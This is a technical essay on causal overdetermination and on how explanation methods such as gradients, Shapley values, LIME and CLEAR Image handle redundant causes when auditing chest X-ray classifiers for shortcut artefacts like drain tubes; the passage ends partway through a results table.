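Halpern and Pearl's original definition (2001) and their 2005 update both allow other variables to be set to values they did not actually have when testing for a cause. Both restrict these settings so that unused backups, such as Billy's throw, do not count as causes. An auditor may therefore suppose that the fluid is absent (F = 0). The diagnosis is then positive with the tube and negative without it, so the tube is a cause.

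Halpern's modified definition allows the auditor to hold other variables only at their actual values. With F = 1, the diagnosis is positive with or without the tube, so the tube is not a cause. Changing F and T together reverses the diagnosis, so the pair is the cause and the tube is "part of a cause". An auditor who looks for parts of causes will still find the tube. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones.

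The verdicts on the tube, in an image with both features, are as follows.

| Account | May the fluid be absent when testing the tube? | Verdict on the tube |
|---|---|---|
| Simple counterfactual dependence | No | Not a cause, though the pair is |
| Necessary element of a sufficient set | Yes, the set can omit it | A cause |
| Original and updated Halpern-Pearl | Yes | A cause |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Not when testing the tube alone | Part of a cause |

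These accounts agree on every output of the classifier but differ on whether the auditor must leave the fluid in place while varying the tube. With the fluid in place, varying the tube doesn't change the diagnosis, but once the fluid is removed, the diagnosis depends on the tube.

Allowing any setting can make something count as a cause when it had no effect. Halpern gives the example of an assassin who decides not to poison someone's coffee while a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway. Under the original and updated definitions, the antidote caused the victim to survive, because it would have mattered if there had been poison, but most people would disagree. This kind of error is fairly harmless in an artefact audit, because a developer would want to know about a feature that did nothing in one image but would determine the prediction for another.

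The result under the modified definition also depends on which variables the auditor includes. In an example adapted from Halpern, the auditor adds a variable for each route to the diagnosis: fluid without a tube, a tube without fluid, and both. Only "both" is 1 in the actual image. The auditor can now hold "fluid without a tube" at its actual value of 0 and erase the tube. No route remains, so the diagnosis becomes negative and the tube now counts as a cause under the modified definition.

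Suppose the auditor adds only "a tube without fluid" and writes the diagnosis as positive when either that variable or F is 1. The fluid is then the only cause, and the tube is not part of any cause. Yet both models give the same diagnosis as the toy classifier for every image. Halpern considers this a strength, since adding variables indicates which details of the mechanism matter. In an audit, however, adding variables could hide an artefact, so they should correspond to real components of the program that the auditor can hold fixed.

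Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, define a sufficient cause in a way that suits the artefact problem better. It must guarantee the output in every context, that is, in every possible image. At least one element of it must be part of an actual cause, and it must contain nothing superfluous. The tube alone meets these conditions. Chockler and Halpern contrast this with a definition by Mothilal and colleagues, which requires some subset of the explanation to be an actual cause without adding anything from outside the explanation. When any one of three features is enough to produce the output, that definition accepts only the three together as an explanation. It would list the tube only in combination with the fluid, and a reader could easily mistake them for joint causes.

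Some philosophers doubt that there is always a single right answer about what caused an event. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, argues that a theory of causation should capture the many ways in which events can be connected, instead of one causal relation. Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, argues that it can be indeterminate whether one thing caused another, and applies the idea to overdetermination. An auditor can accept either view, because the classifier still gives a definite prediction when there is a tube and no fluid.

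### Degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern replace the yes-or-no verdict on causation with a number, the degree of responsibility. A cause has degree 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the effect depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k = 0 and each vote has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each vote has responsibility 1/6.

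When the image shows only a tube, the diagnosis already depends on it, so the tube's responsibility is 1. When the image also shows fluid, the diagnosis depends on the tube only after one change, removing the fluid, so k = 1 and the tube's responsibility is 1/2. If a third feature were also sufficient for the diagnosis, the tube's responsibility would be 1/3.

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, give a newer formula for responsibility under the modified definition. It is 1 divided by the total number of variables in the cause and variables held fixed, using the smallest total that works. For the fluid and the tube, with nothing held fixed, this is again 1/2, so responsibility is the same whether the tube is a cause or only part of one.

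Responsibility is much less easily masked than the effect measured by a removal test. In the audit of 100 X-rays, the tube has responsibility 1/2 in 98 images and 1 in the other two, an average of 0.51. Removing the tube lowered the probability by an average of 0.026. Chockler and Halpern define blame as a similar average, the expected degree of responsibility given what an agent knows. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and none knows which of them has the only live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

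Responsibility depends on how many changes are needed to make a feature decisive, not on the feature's strength. Suppose the tube's weight were 3 instead of 10. A tube alone would give a probability of only 0.12, so it could not produce a positive diagnosis by itself. But if fluid shadows can be faint, the tube can still change the diagnosis. At F = 0.4, the sum is 2 with the tube and −1 without it. One change to the fluid makes the tube decisive, so its responsibility is 1/2, the same as in the toy classifier. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) contains a similar case with two voters who control blocks of 8 and 3 votes. The smaller block has responsibility 1/2 because it would be decisive if the larger one split 4–4.

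An unused backup has responsibility 0. For example, Suzy has responsibility 1/2 for the broken bottle and Billy has 0. If a program checked for fluid first and for a tube second, the tube would have responsibility 0 in every image that showed both. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility, which suggests that it captures the everyday concept. But a developer needs to know what the model will do with the next patient, and an insertion test shows that more directly.

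### How narrowly to define the effect

The verdicts so far are based on a positive or negative diagnosis, but the classifier returns a probability, so whether an image counts as overdetermined depends on which probabilities count as the same effect.

The strictest choice is to require exactly the same probability. Then nothing is redundant, because 0.9999997 requires both the fluid and the tube. The philosopher Martin Bunzl made this argument about the rocks. Each rock affects exactly how the window shatters, so without it a slightly different shattering would have occurred. On this view the rocks are joint causes, and overdetermination never happens. Schaffer objects that the same standard would make a dog barking in the distance a cause of a murder, since the sound slightly affects how the murder takes place. In a neural network, any pixel that altered the last decimal place of the output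 would count as a cause by this standard.

A very broad effect creates the opposite problem. Suppose a hospital marker had a weight of 5.2 in the toy classifier. The marker alone would give a probability of 0.55, while fluid alone gives 0.9933. If the effect is "above 0.5", both are sufficient causes, and calling the diagnosis overdetermined hides the large difference between them. White and colleagues cite a 2009 work by the philosopher L. A. Paul for the principle that the effect should be narrow enough for all its sufficient causes to have nearly the same impact. They define the effect as a probability above 0.99, but users can choose another threshold.

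Whether the features count as redundant depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.99, the tube and the fluid are each sufficient, because either alone gives 0.9933, so an image with both is overdetermined. At 0.999, neither is sufficient alone but the two together are, so they become joint causes. A small change in the model can have a similar effect. With a weight of 9.5 instead of 10, the tube alone would give 0.989 and would no longer be sufficient at 0.99.

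A doctor would treat 0.989 and 0.9933 as the same confident diagnosis. An audit for harm to patients therefore also needs to test predictions at the threshold where the hospital acts. If that threshold is 0.5, a model weight of 9.5 for the tube still produces a false positive in every patient whose fluid has drained.

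## What do common explanation methods report when causes are redundant?

To find out what a classifier uses, developers usually run an attribution tool rather than edit images by hand. The tool scores how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. Different tools give very different scores to a drain tube in an image that also shows fluid. The toy classifier, sigmoid(−5 + 10F + 10T), is simple enough that each score can be calculated exactly.

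### Gradients and saturation

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. It takes little compute, and many tools colour each pixel of an image by its gradient. For the toy classifier, the gradient for the tube is 10p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. When the image shows both fluid and a tube, p is 0.9999997 and the gradient is 0.000003. The gradient for the fluid is the same, so a gradient map would make both features look unimportant.

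The gradient is small because the sigmoid saturates, meaning it flattens at high values. This can happen without redundant causes. In an image with a tube and no fluid, for example, the gradient is only 0.066, although removing the tube would lower the probability by 0.987.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Not Just A Black Box* that sigmoid units have near-zero gradients at high and low inputs, even when those inputs are very significant. They trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contained both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. Multiplying each gradient by its input missed GATA, but their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns.

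A year later, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used the word "saturation" for a failure that also affects removal tests. In the paper's example, a small network's output stops rising once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradients are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged.

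DeepLIFT avoids the problem by comparing the input with a reference input and dividing the whole change in output among the features. The integrated gradients method adds up the gradients along a path from the reference to the input, so it includes the steep part of the curve. If the reference is an image with neither feature, both methods give the tube a score of 0.497.

That score still depends on how many other causes are present. In an image with only a tube, DeepLIFT would give the tube 0.987, so adding fluid halves its score. With ten equally strong features, each would get 0.099, and a developer who ignored scores below 0.1 would miss them all. The 2016 paper contains a similar example and recommends scoring the sum inside the sigmoid instead. The tube then contributes 10 however many other features are present.

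### Removing one feature at a time

Some tools score each part of the image with the removal test, hiding one part at a time. The tube and the fluid therefore each score only 0.0067.

This failure was known before DeepLIFT. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) describes asking someone for the value of "1 OR 1". If the first 1 is hidden, the answer is still 1, so the first value seems irrelevant. The second seems irrelevant for the same reason. The paper refers to further examples in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2009 work.

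The probability that remains after removing a feature can be more informative than the size of the drop. In the toy image, hiding the fluid leaves only the tube to produce the remaining probability of 0.9933, so the tube is sufficient for a high probability. In a real X-ray, however, hiding the fluid leaves many other features, any of which might be responsible.

### Shapley values

Štrumbelj and Kononenko solved this by measuring each feature's effect in the presence of every possible subset of the others, which gives its Shapley value. For the toy image, there are only two orders in which to add the features. Adding the tube to an image with neither feature raises the probability by 0.9866, while adding it after the fluid raises the probability by only 0.0067. The tube's average is 0.497, and the fluid gets the same score by symmetry. The two scores add up to 0.993, the difference in probability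 between an image with both features and an image with neither.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made Shapley values a standard tool under the name SHAP. It proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The scores must add up to the actual output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. Averaging over every order of adding features takes too long when there are many, so the paper's Kernel SHAP method estimates the scores using weighted linear regression on a sample of altered inputs.

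Shapley values are a clear improvement for an artefact search, because a score of 0.497 would attract attention and 0.000003 would not. But the size of the score depends on how the tool replaces missing features. If it draws each missing value at random from a set in which all four combinations of fluid and tube are equally common, the average prediction is already 0.748 when both features are missing. That leaves only 0.252 to divide between them, so the tube's score falls to 0.126. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment in which integrated gradients with two different baselines gave most features scores of different signs, for the same model and input.

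### Local linear fits

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one near a single input. For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches, greys out random selections of them and records the model's probability each time. It then fits a linear equation to the results, giving more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. Each patch's coefficient is its attribution score.

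LIME can expose artefacts. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The classifier relied partly on the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Deleting the message headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

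With all four combinations of fluid and tube weighted equally, the best linear fit to the toy classifier is

p ≈ 0.252 + 0.497F + 0.497T.

The tube's coefficient equals its Shapley value, but the equation describes the classifier poorly. It predicts a probability of 0.748 for an image with either feature alone, when the true probability is 0.993. For an image with both features, it predicts 1.245, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

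LIME gives more weight to images close to the original, and when this weighting is very strong, it can hide a redundant artefact. The tube's coefficient falls from 0.497 to 0.333 if each removed feature halves an image's weight, and to 0.096 if each removal cuts the weight to a tenth. In the second case, the fit depends mostly on images that still contain at least one of the two causes, so the coefficient approaches the removal test's score of 0.0067.

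### Counterfactual search

*Additive Models Explained* (2025) formally defines one version of counterfactual search as deciding, for a given number d, whether changing at most d features can change the prediction. For the toy image, the answer is no when d = 1 and yes when d = 2, because reversing the diagnosis requires removing both the fluid and the tube.

The limit on the number of changes therefore matters. White and Garcez write that counterfactual tools usually aim to change only a few features, since short explanations are easier to use. But in the X-rays that White and colleagues studied, replacing a single segment reversed the diagnosis in only 17% of cases, so a search that stopped at one change would have found nothing for most images. Another 30% required two segments, 24% three and 24% four. In the remaining 5%, replacing up to four segments was not enough.

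Even a search that allows several changes may return only the closest counterfactual, which, as Baron argued, can leave other causes out.

### The same scores for a different mechanism

The joint classifier, sigmoid(−15 + 10F + 10T), requires both features for a positive diagnosis. Unlike the toy classifier, it would not misdiagnose a patient whose fluid had drained. The table compares each method's output for the tube when both features are present.

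| Quantity | Toy classifier (either feature is enough) | Joint classifier (both are necessary) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.000003 | 0.066 |
| Drop when the tube is removed | 0.0067 | 0.9866 |
| Shapley value, starting from neither feature | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Coefficient in an equally weighted linear fit | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Smallest change that reverses the diagnosis | Remove both | Remove either |
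| True probability with the tube alone | 0.9933 | 0.0067 |

The Shapley values match because the tube makes the same two contributions in both classifiers, but in opposite orders. In the toy classifier, it adds 0.9866 if it comes first and 0.0067 if it comes second. In the joint classifier, these values are swapped. Averaging them discards the order, which is the only difference between the classifiers. A score of 0.497 therefore shows that the tube matters, but not whether it could produce a diagnosis by itself.

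Replacing the average with another summary doesn't help. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) proposes taking the minimum contribution instead, to select features for a model and drop any that add nothing once the others are known. In one example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ directly influences the outcome. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so X₁ and X₂ score above zero even though X₃ makes them redundant. The minimum correctly gives both zero.

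For the tube, the minimum is 0.0067 in both classifiers. This is sensible for choosing which features to collect, but it would lead an auditor to dismiss the artefact. The maximum would be 0.9866 in both, which would alert the auditor to the tube but still not distinguish a tube that acts alone from one that requires fluid. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) detects both redundancy and synergy from how a feature's contribution changes with its place in the order, which the minimum and maximum leave out.

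### Can LIME and Kernel SHAP identify overdetermination?

White and colleagues say that neither method can account for redundant causes, because both fit a linear equation. Suppose that two segments are each sufficient for a probability above 0.99. The equation would have to give more than 0.99 when either segment is present alone and at most 1 when both are present, so each segment could add less than 0.01 to the other. The equation would then have to give more than 0.98 with neither segment present, which would be wrong if the classifier gives a low probability to an image without them.

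This argument is correct about what a linear equation in probabilities can represent. Kernel SHAP has the same problem as LIME, even though its equation must match the true probability exactly when no features are present and when all of them are. When only a tube is present, its scores imply a probability of about 0.50 in both classifiers, but the true values are 0.9933 and 0.0067. White and Garcez add that Kernel SHAP's coefficients do not directly give the effect of changing a feature.

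But the data that these tools collect can still reveal overdetermination. LIME records the classifier's probability for many altered images, some of which may contain only one of the causes. In the toy example, the linear equation differs from each of the four true probabilities by 0.245. Its estimate is too high when both features are present and too low when only one is. For the joint classifier, the errors have the opposite signs. White and colleagues criticise LIME for not reporting its fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues had recognised that a linear explanation might be unfaithful to a highly non-linear model. They suggested measuring the error and using it to choose a different kind of explanation, such as a decision tree, but left that for future work.

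Kernel SHAP can also calculate scores in log-odds, which for these classifiers are the sum inside the sigmoid. The SHAP software's documentation describes this option, but the default setting leaves probabilities as they are. In log-odds, the tube scores 10 in both classifiers, but the starting value is −5 for the toy classifier and −15 for the joint classifier. Adding the tube's score to the starting value gives 5 and −5, or probabilities of 0.9933 and 0.0067. An auditor who used both the score and the starting value would correctly conclude that the tube is sufficient only in the toy classifier.

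This works because both classifiers add up their features before applying the sigmoid. It fails for sigmoid(−5 + 10 × max(F, T)), where a second cause adds nothing. The log-odds are −5 with neither feature and 5 with one or both, so each feature gets a Shapley value of 5. Adding 5 to −5 gives 0, which wrongly implies a probability of 0.5 for the tube alone. A sigmoid equation could fit all four cases closely if it didn't have to match exactly the probability when both features are present. CLEAR Image uses an equation of this kind.

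White and colleagues' claim therefore holds for the default scores from LIME and Kernel SHAP, but it is too strong if applied to everything an auditor could learn from the two methods.

### Interaction scores

The most direct reply to White and colleagues is to score pairs of features as well as single ones. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes one common definition of the interaction between two features, which takes one feature's Shapley value when the other is always present and subtracts its value when the other is always absent. For the toy classifier, the tube's value is 0.0067 with fluid always present and 0.9866 with fluid always absent, so the interaction is −0.980. For the joint classifier, it is +0.980. A negative interaction indicates that the features can replace each other, and a positive one indicates that they work together.

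Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method already calculated this information as an intermediate step. For "1 OR 1", with hidden values equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected answer is 3/4. Revealing either value raises it by 1/4, and revealing both also raises it by only 1/4, so the method calculates an interaction of −1/4. It then adds half of this interaction to each value's 1/4, which gives each a score of 1/8. A reader can't tell from the final scores alone that the interaction was negative.

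A negative interaction can also come from what Oh (2026) calls gating, where an input that is off switches off the other one. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* finds an interaction of −0.25 both for an OR rule with both inputs on, where the inputs are redundant, and for an AND rule with one input on and the other off, where there is gating. The toy and joint classifiers show the same ambiguity if the tool replaces missing features at random from an even mixture of the four combinations. The interaction is −0.245 both for the toy classifier on an image with fluid and a tube and for the joint classifier on an image with a tube and no fluid. The tube is enough for a diagnosis in the first case but has almost no effect in the second.

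Oh resolves this by measuring three effects for each feature. The standalone effect is how much the feature adds to the prediction when it is the only input feature placed in a background example. The in-context effect is how much the prediction falls when only that feature is replaced. The third effect is how much all the other features add without it. For the tube in the toy image, with an empty background, these effects are 0.987, 0.0067 and 0.987. The tube has a large effect alone, but replacing it in the full image barely changes the prediction because the rest of the image has the same effect without it, so Oh's rules label it "redundant". In the joint classifier, the effects are 0.0067, 0.987 and 0.0067, which Oh's rules label "amplified".

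Oh tested these labels on random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks trained on data from known rules. Shapley methods that used only a feature's own score and the pairwise interaction never distinguished redundant from gated features. Oh's method correctly labelled 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated ones. Adding its measurement of the remaining features to a Shapley interaction method worked about as well, so the advantage comes from that measurement rather than from Oh's way of estimating effects. On real tabular data, 45% to 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels.

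The method suits an artefact audit because the auditor doesn't have to know which other feature makes the tube redundant. By contrast, Oh's score for pairs keeps every other feature in place, so a third sufficient cause can hide the interaction. If the toy classifier also gave a weight of 10 to a hospital marker, and all three features were present, the interaction between fluid and tube would shrink from −0.980 to −0.0067, but the tube's standalone effect would still be 0.987. Oh's experiments used tables with named columns, so an X-ray would first have to be divided into meaningful parts. The labels also depend on a threshold for the smallest effect that counts.

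### Testing sets of features

An auditor can also test sets of features directly. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes two such tests for judging attribution scores. The sufficiency test keeps only the highest-scoring features and measures how much of the model's confidence remains. The sensitivity test removes the highest-scoring features together and measures how much the model's confidence falls.

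Keeping only the tube lowers the toy classifier's probability by 0.0067 and the joint classifier's by 0.9866. The sufficiency test therefore distinguishes the two classifiers even though their Shapley values are identical. The sensitivity test on the pair gives 0.993 for both, so it shows that they depend on the two features but not how the features combine.

Both tests rely on the initial scores to choose the set. If a gradient map gives the tube a score near zero, the auditor may never include it in the set. Testing every set would avoid this but, like Baron's proposal to test every group of features, would require a very large number of tests.

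### When the features are correlated in the data

The calculations so far assume that a tool can switch fluid and tube on and off separately. In hospital data the two usually occur together, and Shapley values can handle this in two ways. Interventional values replace a missing feature with values from other examples, regardless of the features that remain. Conditional values use only replacements that are plausible given the remaining features, so an image with a tube would probably get fluid too. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two versions can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated, so "the Shapley value" of a feature is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies the version.

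The choice between conditional and interventional values can decide whether an audit finds the artefact, as in Gao and Zhao's experiment with coloured digits. Unlike the toy classifier, sigmoid(−5 + 20F) ignores tubes. If half the training images show both fluid and a tube and half show neither, the tube's conditional value for an image with both features is 0.248 in both classifiers, because seeing a tube implies fluid and therefore a positive diagnosis. The tube's interventional value is 0.248 in the toy classifier and 0 in the one that ignores tubes, so only the interventional value measures reliance on the tube.

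Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally, then suggest assuming that features are independent to simplify the calculation. This assumption gives the interventional version, which is better for detecting artefacts than the conditional one. It requires running the model on images with a tube and no fluid, which may be rare or absent in the training data, but those are the images on which a model that relies on tubes will fail.

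*InstaSHAP* (2025) describes a related problem with correlated inputs. Their Shapley values can mix synergy, where features have an additional effect together, with redundancy, where they carry the same information. A single score doesn't show how much of each it contains.

Correlation also makes scores unstable from one training run to the next. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly related, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every pair) all at once, because equally good models can rank the same two features in opposite orders. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68% had unstable rankings.

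In the toy classifier, for example, when fluid and tube always appear together in the training data, their weights receive identical updates, so whichever weight was larger at the random start is still larger at the end. One run might produce a classifier that relies mostly on fluid and another run one that relies mostly on the tube, though both make the same predictions on every training image.

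Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging their scores and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. This is useful for learning what a training procedure tends to produce, but less useful for auditing a model that a hospital already runs, because the average could show a tie between fluid and tube even if that model relies mostly on the tube.

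## How does CLEAR Image detect several sufficient causes in one image?

CLEAR Image, developed by White and colleagues, mixes parts of an X-ray showing disease with parts of a healthy version of the same image and fits an equation to the classifier's responses. The equation shows which parts are sufficient for the diagnosis.

### Making the altered images

The contrast image is the healthy version of the X-ray. A real X-ray of the same patient in the same position without the disease rarely exists, so White and colleagues generate one with StarGAN-V2. This is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which one is trained to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. StarGAN-V2 can change any part of the picture that is related to the target class, including parts irrelevant to the disease. They therefore cut the lungs out of the generated image, paste them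 into the original X-ray and blur the join, so the contrast image matches the original outside the lungs.

CLEAR Image then divides both images into the same segments. It starts with the areas where the two images differ most in brightness. These often miss regions that matter to the classifier, so it also divides the areas where the images differ little, using their texture and brightness. If replacing any one segment reverses the diagnosis, the segmentation is finished. Otherwise the algorithm raises the minimum segment size and tries again, within the user's limits on the number of segments.

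The choice of segments affects what counts as overdetermined. Suppose two neighbouring patches of fluid in an X-ray are each enough for a diagnosis. The report will show two sufficient causes if the algorithm treats the patches as separate segments, but only one if it merges them.

Next, CLEAR Image makes a new image for every way of replacing one to four segments, and records the classifier's probability for each. An X-ray with 12 segments gives 793 altered images. An altered image is a counterfactual if it reverses the diagnosis and every replacement in it was needed to do so.

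### Fitting the equation

CLEAR Image turns each altered image into a row of numbers, with 1 for each original segment, 0 for each replaced one, and the classifier's probability at the end. For example, if an image has four segments, the first is replaced, and the classifier returns a probability of 0.75, the row is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0.75. CLEAR Image then fits a logistic regression to these rows. The fitted equation has the same form as the toy classifier. It takes the sigmoid of the sum of an intercept and a coefficient for each original segment present. The coefficients are used as the segments' importance scores.

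This equation can represent redundancy, unlike the linear fits in LIME and Kernel SHAP. In the default settings of a 2021 version of the paper, White and colleagues limit the equation to six segments and leave out interaction terms. They also give counterfactual images a weight of 200, which makes the equation fit best where the diagnosis changes.

CLEAR Image then measures the equation's fidelity error. In the X-ray where replacing segments 4 and 11 reversed the diagnosis, the error was only 0.01, because the equation predicted 0.44 and the classifier returned 0.43.

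### Two sufficient causes in one X-ray

White and colleagues use a probability threshold of 0.99, so a segment is sufficient if it alone takes the sum above 4.6. In another X-ray, the intercept is −4.9. This is the sum for the contrast image, where every segment is healthy, and it corresponds to a probability of about 0.007. Putting back only the original segment 9 adds 11.7, giving a sum of 6.8 and a probability of 0.999. Putting back only segment 11 also takes the sum above 4.6. Segments 9 and 11 are therefore each sufficient, and the diagnosis is overdetermined.

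This calculation is an insertion test, whereas the search for counterfactuals is a removal test on groups of segments.

The 2021 version also gives a counterfactual for this X-ray, in which replacing segments 4, 9, 11 and 12 together lowered the probability to 0.09 (the equation predicted 0.08). Segments 9 and 11 both had to be replaced, since leaving either one in place would have kept the probability above 0.99. Segments 4 and 12 had to be replaced too, because a counterfactual contains no unnecessary replacements, so the diagnosis would have remained positive if either had stayed. The X-ray is therefore more redundant at a threshold of 0.5 than the list of two sufficient causes suggests.

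### Is a "sufficient" segment really sufficient?

White and colleagues write that inserting segment 9 guarantees the effect whatever happens to the other segments. This is true only if negative coefficients can't pull the sum below 4.6. Segment 9 exceeds that threshold by 2.2, so another segment with a coefficient of −3 would lower the sum to 3.8 and the probability to 0.978, which is too low. Negative coefficients occur, and White and colleagues count finding them among the method's advantages. A safer rule would add every negative coefficient to the sum before comparing it with 4.6.

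The equation also has to extrapolate. The published method bases it on images with at most four replaced segments, but the claim about segment 9 concerns an image with every other segment replaced, which means 11 replacements in a 12-segment X-ray. The fidelity errors don't test this claim either, because they cover only counterfactuals, which also have at most four replacements. The 2021 version adds images with randomly chosen replacements, which may narrow the gap. An auditor can check the claim directly by pasting segment 9 alone into the contrast image and running the classifier once.

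By default, CLEAR Image reports only single segments as sufficient causes, so it leaves out pairs that are sufficient together. The default equation can't represent some combinations. Suppose a classifier diagnoses effusion when segments A and B are both present, or C and D, but not for A with C or B with D. The coefficients of A and B would have to add up to more than some threshold, as would those of C and D, while the sums for A and C and for B and D stayed below it. This is impossible, because both sets of pairs add up to the same total, the sum of all four coefficients. Users can allow interaction terms, which solve the problem but make the equation harder to read.

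### Results on shapes and X-rays

White and colleagues first tested the method on drawings whose classification rule they knew. Every drawing contained concentric circles, a large ellipse and a small ellipse. A drawing counted as diseased if the large ellipse contained a square and either the small ellipse had a thin outline or there was a triangle. The square was therefore necessary but not sufficient. A drawing with all three features would still count as diseased if it lost either the thin outline or the triangle, but not both.

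An equation without interaction terms can represent this rule. With S for the square, E for the thin ellipse and T for the triangle, one example is

sigmoid(−25 + 20S + 10E + 10T).

The sum is −5 for the square alone, −5 for the thin ellipse and the triangle together, and 5 for the square with either the thin ellipse or the triangle. In the drawing that White and colleagues present, CLEAR Image found an equation with this structure, which required the segment with the square and at least one of the other two.

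The X-ray test used 2,440 images from CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and classifiers trained to separate effusion from no finding. A hospital doctor marked the signs of effusion on 95 test images. The test compared CLEAR Image with LIME, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation. Grad-CAM highlights regions using the activity and gradients in a late layer of the network. Extremal Perturbation searches for the region of a given size that most affects the output.

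The main score comes from a "pointing game", which divides the X-ray into 49 squares and goes through them from most to least highlighted until it has found everything the doctor marked. The score is the number of hits divided by hits plus misses. CLEAR Image beat the other methods by an average of 31% on the drawings and 27% on the X-rays.

The method found 17% of the X-rays (about 16 of the 95) to be overdetermined, and replacing one segment reversed the diagnosis, also in 17% of the X-rays. If the equations are right, these two groups cannot overlap, because replacing one segment cannot reverse the diagnosis when another is sufficient by itself. About two-thirds of the X-rays therefore belong to neither group. In these, the classifier may be adding up weaker evidence from several segments, or the sufficient causes may consist of more than one segment. In both cases, removing one segment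 at a time misses the causes, so it misses them in far more X-rays than the overdetermined ones.

### Why these results say little about artefacts

White and colleagues were not looking for artefacts, and several of their choices make artefacts hard to find. They filtered out X-rays significantly obstructed by devices, so the test contained few images in which a drain might matter. They also replaced regions only within the lungs, so the equation can't cover a hospital marker in the corner of the image.

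The toy classifier shows how CLEAR Image could handle an image that contains both fluid and a tube. If the contrast image lacks both, and each has its own segment, CLEAR Image can recover the correct equation and report two sufficient causes. If the two share a segment, the method reports only that segment, and the auditor can't tell which feature was responsible.

If the GAN removes the fluid but leaves the tube, the contrast image still gets a probability of 0.9933. No replacement can then reverse the diagnosis, so CLEAR Image finds no counterfactual. An auditor should treat such a case as a warning rather than discard it, because something the GAN left in place may be enough to produce the diagnosis.

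The pointing game is also unsuitable for an artefact search because it scores explanations by how well they agree with the doctor. If a classifier relied entirely on a hospital marker, a faithful explanation would highlight the marker and count as a miss. In the 2021 version, White and colleagues criticise other methods for sometimes highlighting parts of an image that are "known to be irrelevant", but a classifier might still use parts that are irrelevant to the disease. The comparison also favours CLEAR Image because it was limited to segments inside the lungs, where doctors look for effusion, while the other methods could highlight any part of the X-ray. The fidelity errors are better evidence about the classifier because they don't depend on the doctor's marks.

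The explanations also depend on the contrast image. A GAN can generate this image, but GANs need a lot of data, and their training can be unstable or produce images with too little variety. White and colleagues found that X-rays with generated lungs resembled real healthy X-rays more closely than versions with blurred or black lungs did. For brain scans aligned to a common template, they suggest using a real scan from the other class. If no contrast image is available, CLEAR Image can use black or blurred patches. White and colleagues expect its fidelity to be similar to LIME's in that case, but the user would still see the error.

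### Removing the disease and keeping the artefact

Newer image editors mostly use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images step by step. To edit an X-ray, the software adds noise and then removes it while a text prompt or a classifier steers the result. An auditor using such an editor can choose which feature to change, instead of relying on segments that may not match any feature.

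*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to test whether a pneumothorax classifier relied on chest drains. Only 1% of the images in the classifier's dataset showed a drain without a pneumothorax, and the real test set had 16 such images. *RadEdit* made 628 more by erasing the pneumothorax from X-rays and keeping the drain. The classifier's accuracy was 93.3% on the real test set but 17.9% on the edited images, so it still diagnosed a pneumothorax in about 82% of them.

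The edits might have left traces of the disease. To check this, Pérez-García and colleagues tested another classifier, which they had also trained to outline pneumothoraces and drains. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the real images and 81.7% on the edited ones, so most of the first classifier's errors were probably not due to poor editing.

This test removes the disease and leaves the drain, so it works even when either one alone would be enough to produce the original diagnosis. It corresponds to the third row of the toy classifier's table, a tube with no fluid. However, someone has to suspect drains in advance and mark where they are. Without those marks, the existing editor LANCE erased the drain along with the pneumothorax, because its diffusion model had learned from its training data that the two go together. An editor can therefore have the same bias as the classifier it is supposed to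 test.

### Adding and removing the artefact itself

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, edited the artefact without changing the disease. They trained classifiers on datasets in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the diseased images contained an artefact. Then they removed the artefact from test images that had it, added it to those that didn't, and measured the average change in the predicted probability of disease.

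| Artefact and diagnosis | Diseased training images with the artefact | Average fall after removal | Average rise after insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| | 75% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
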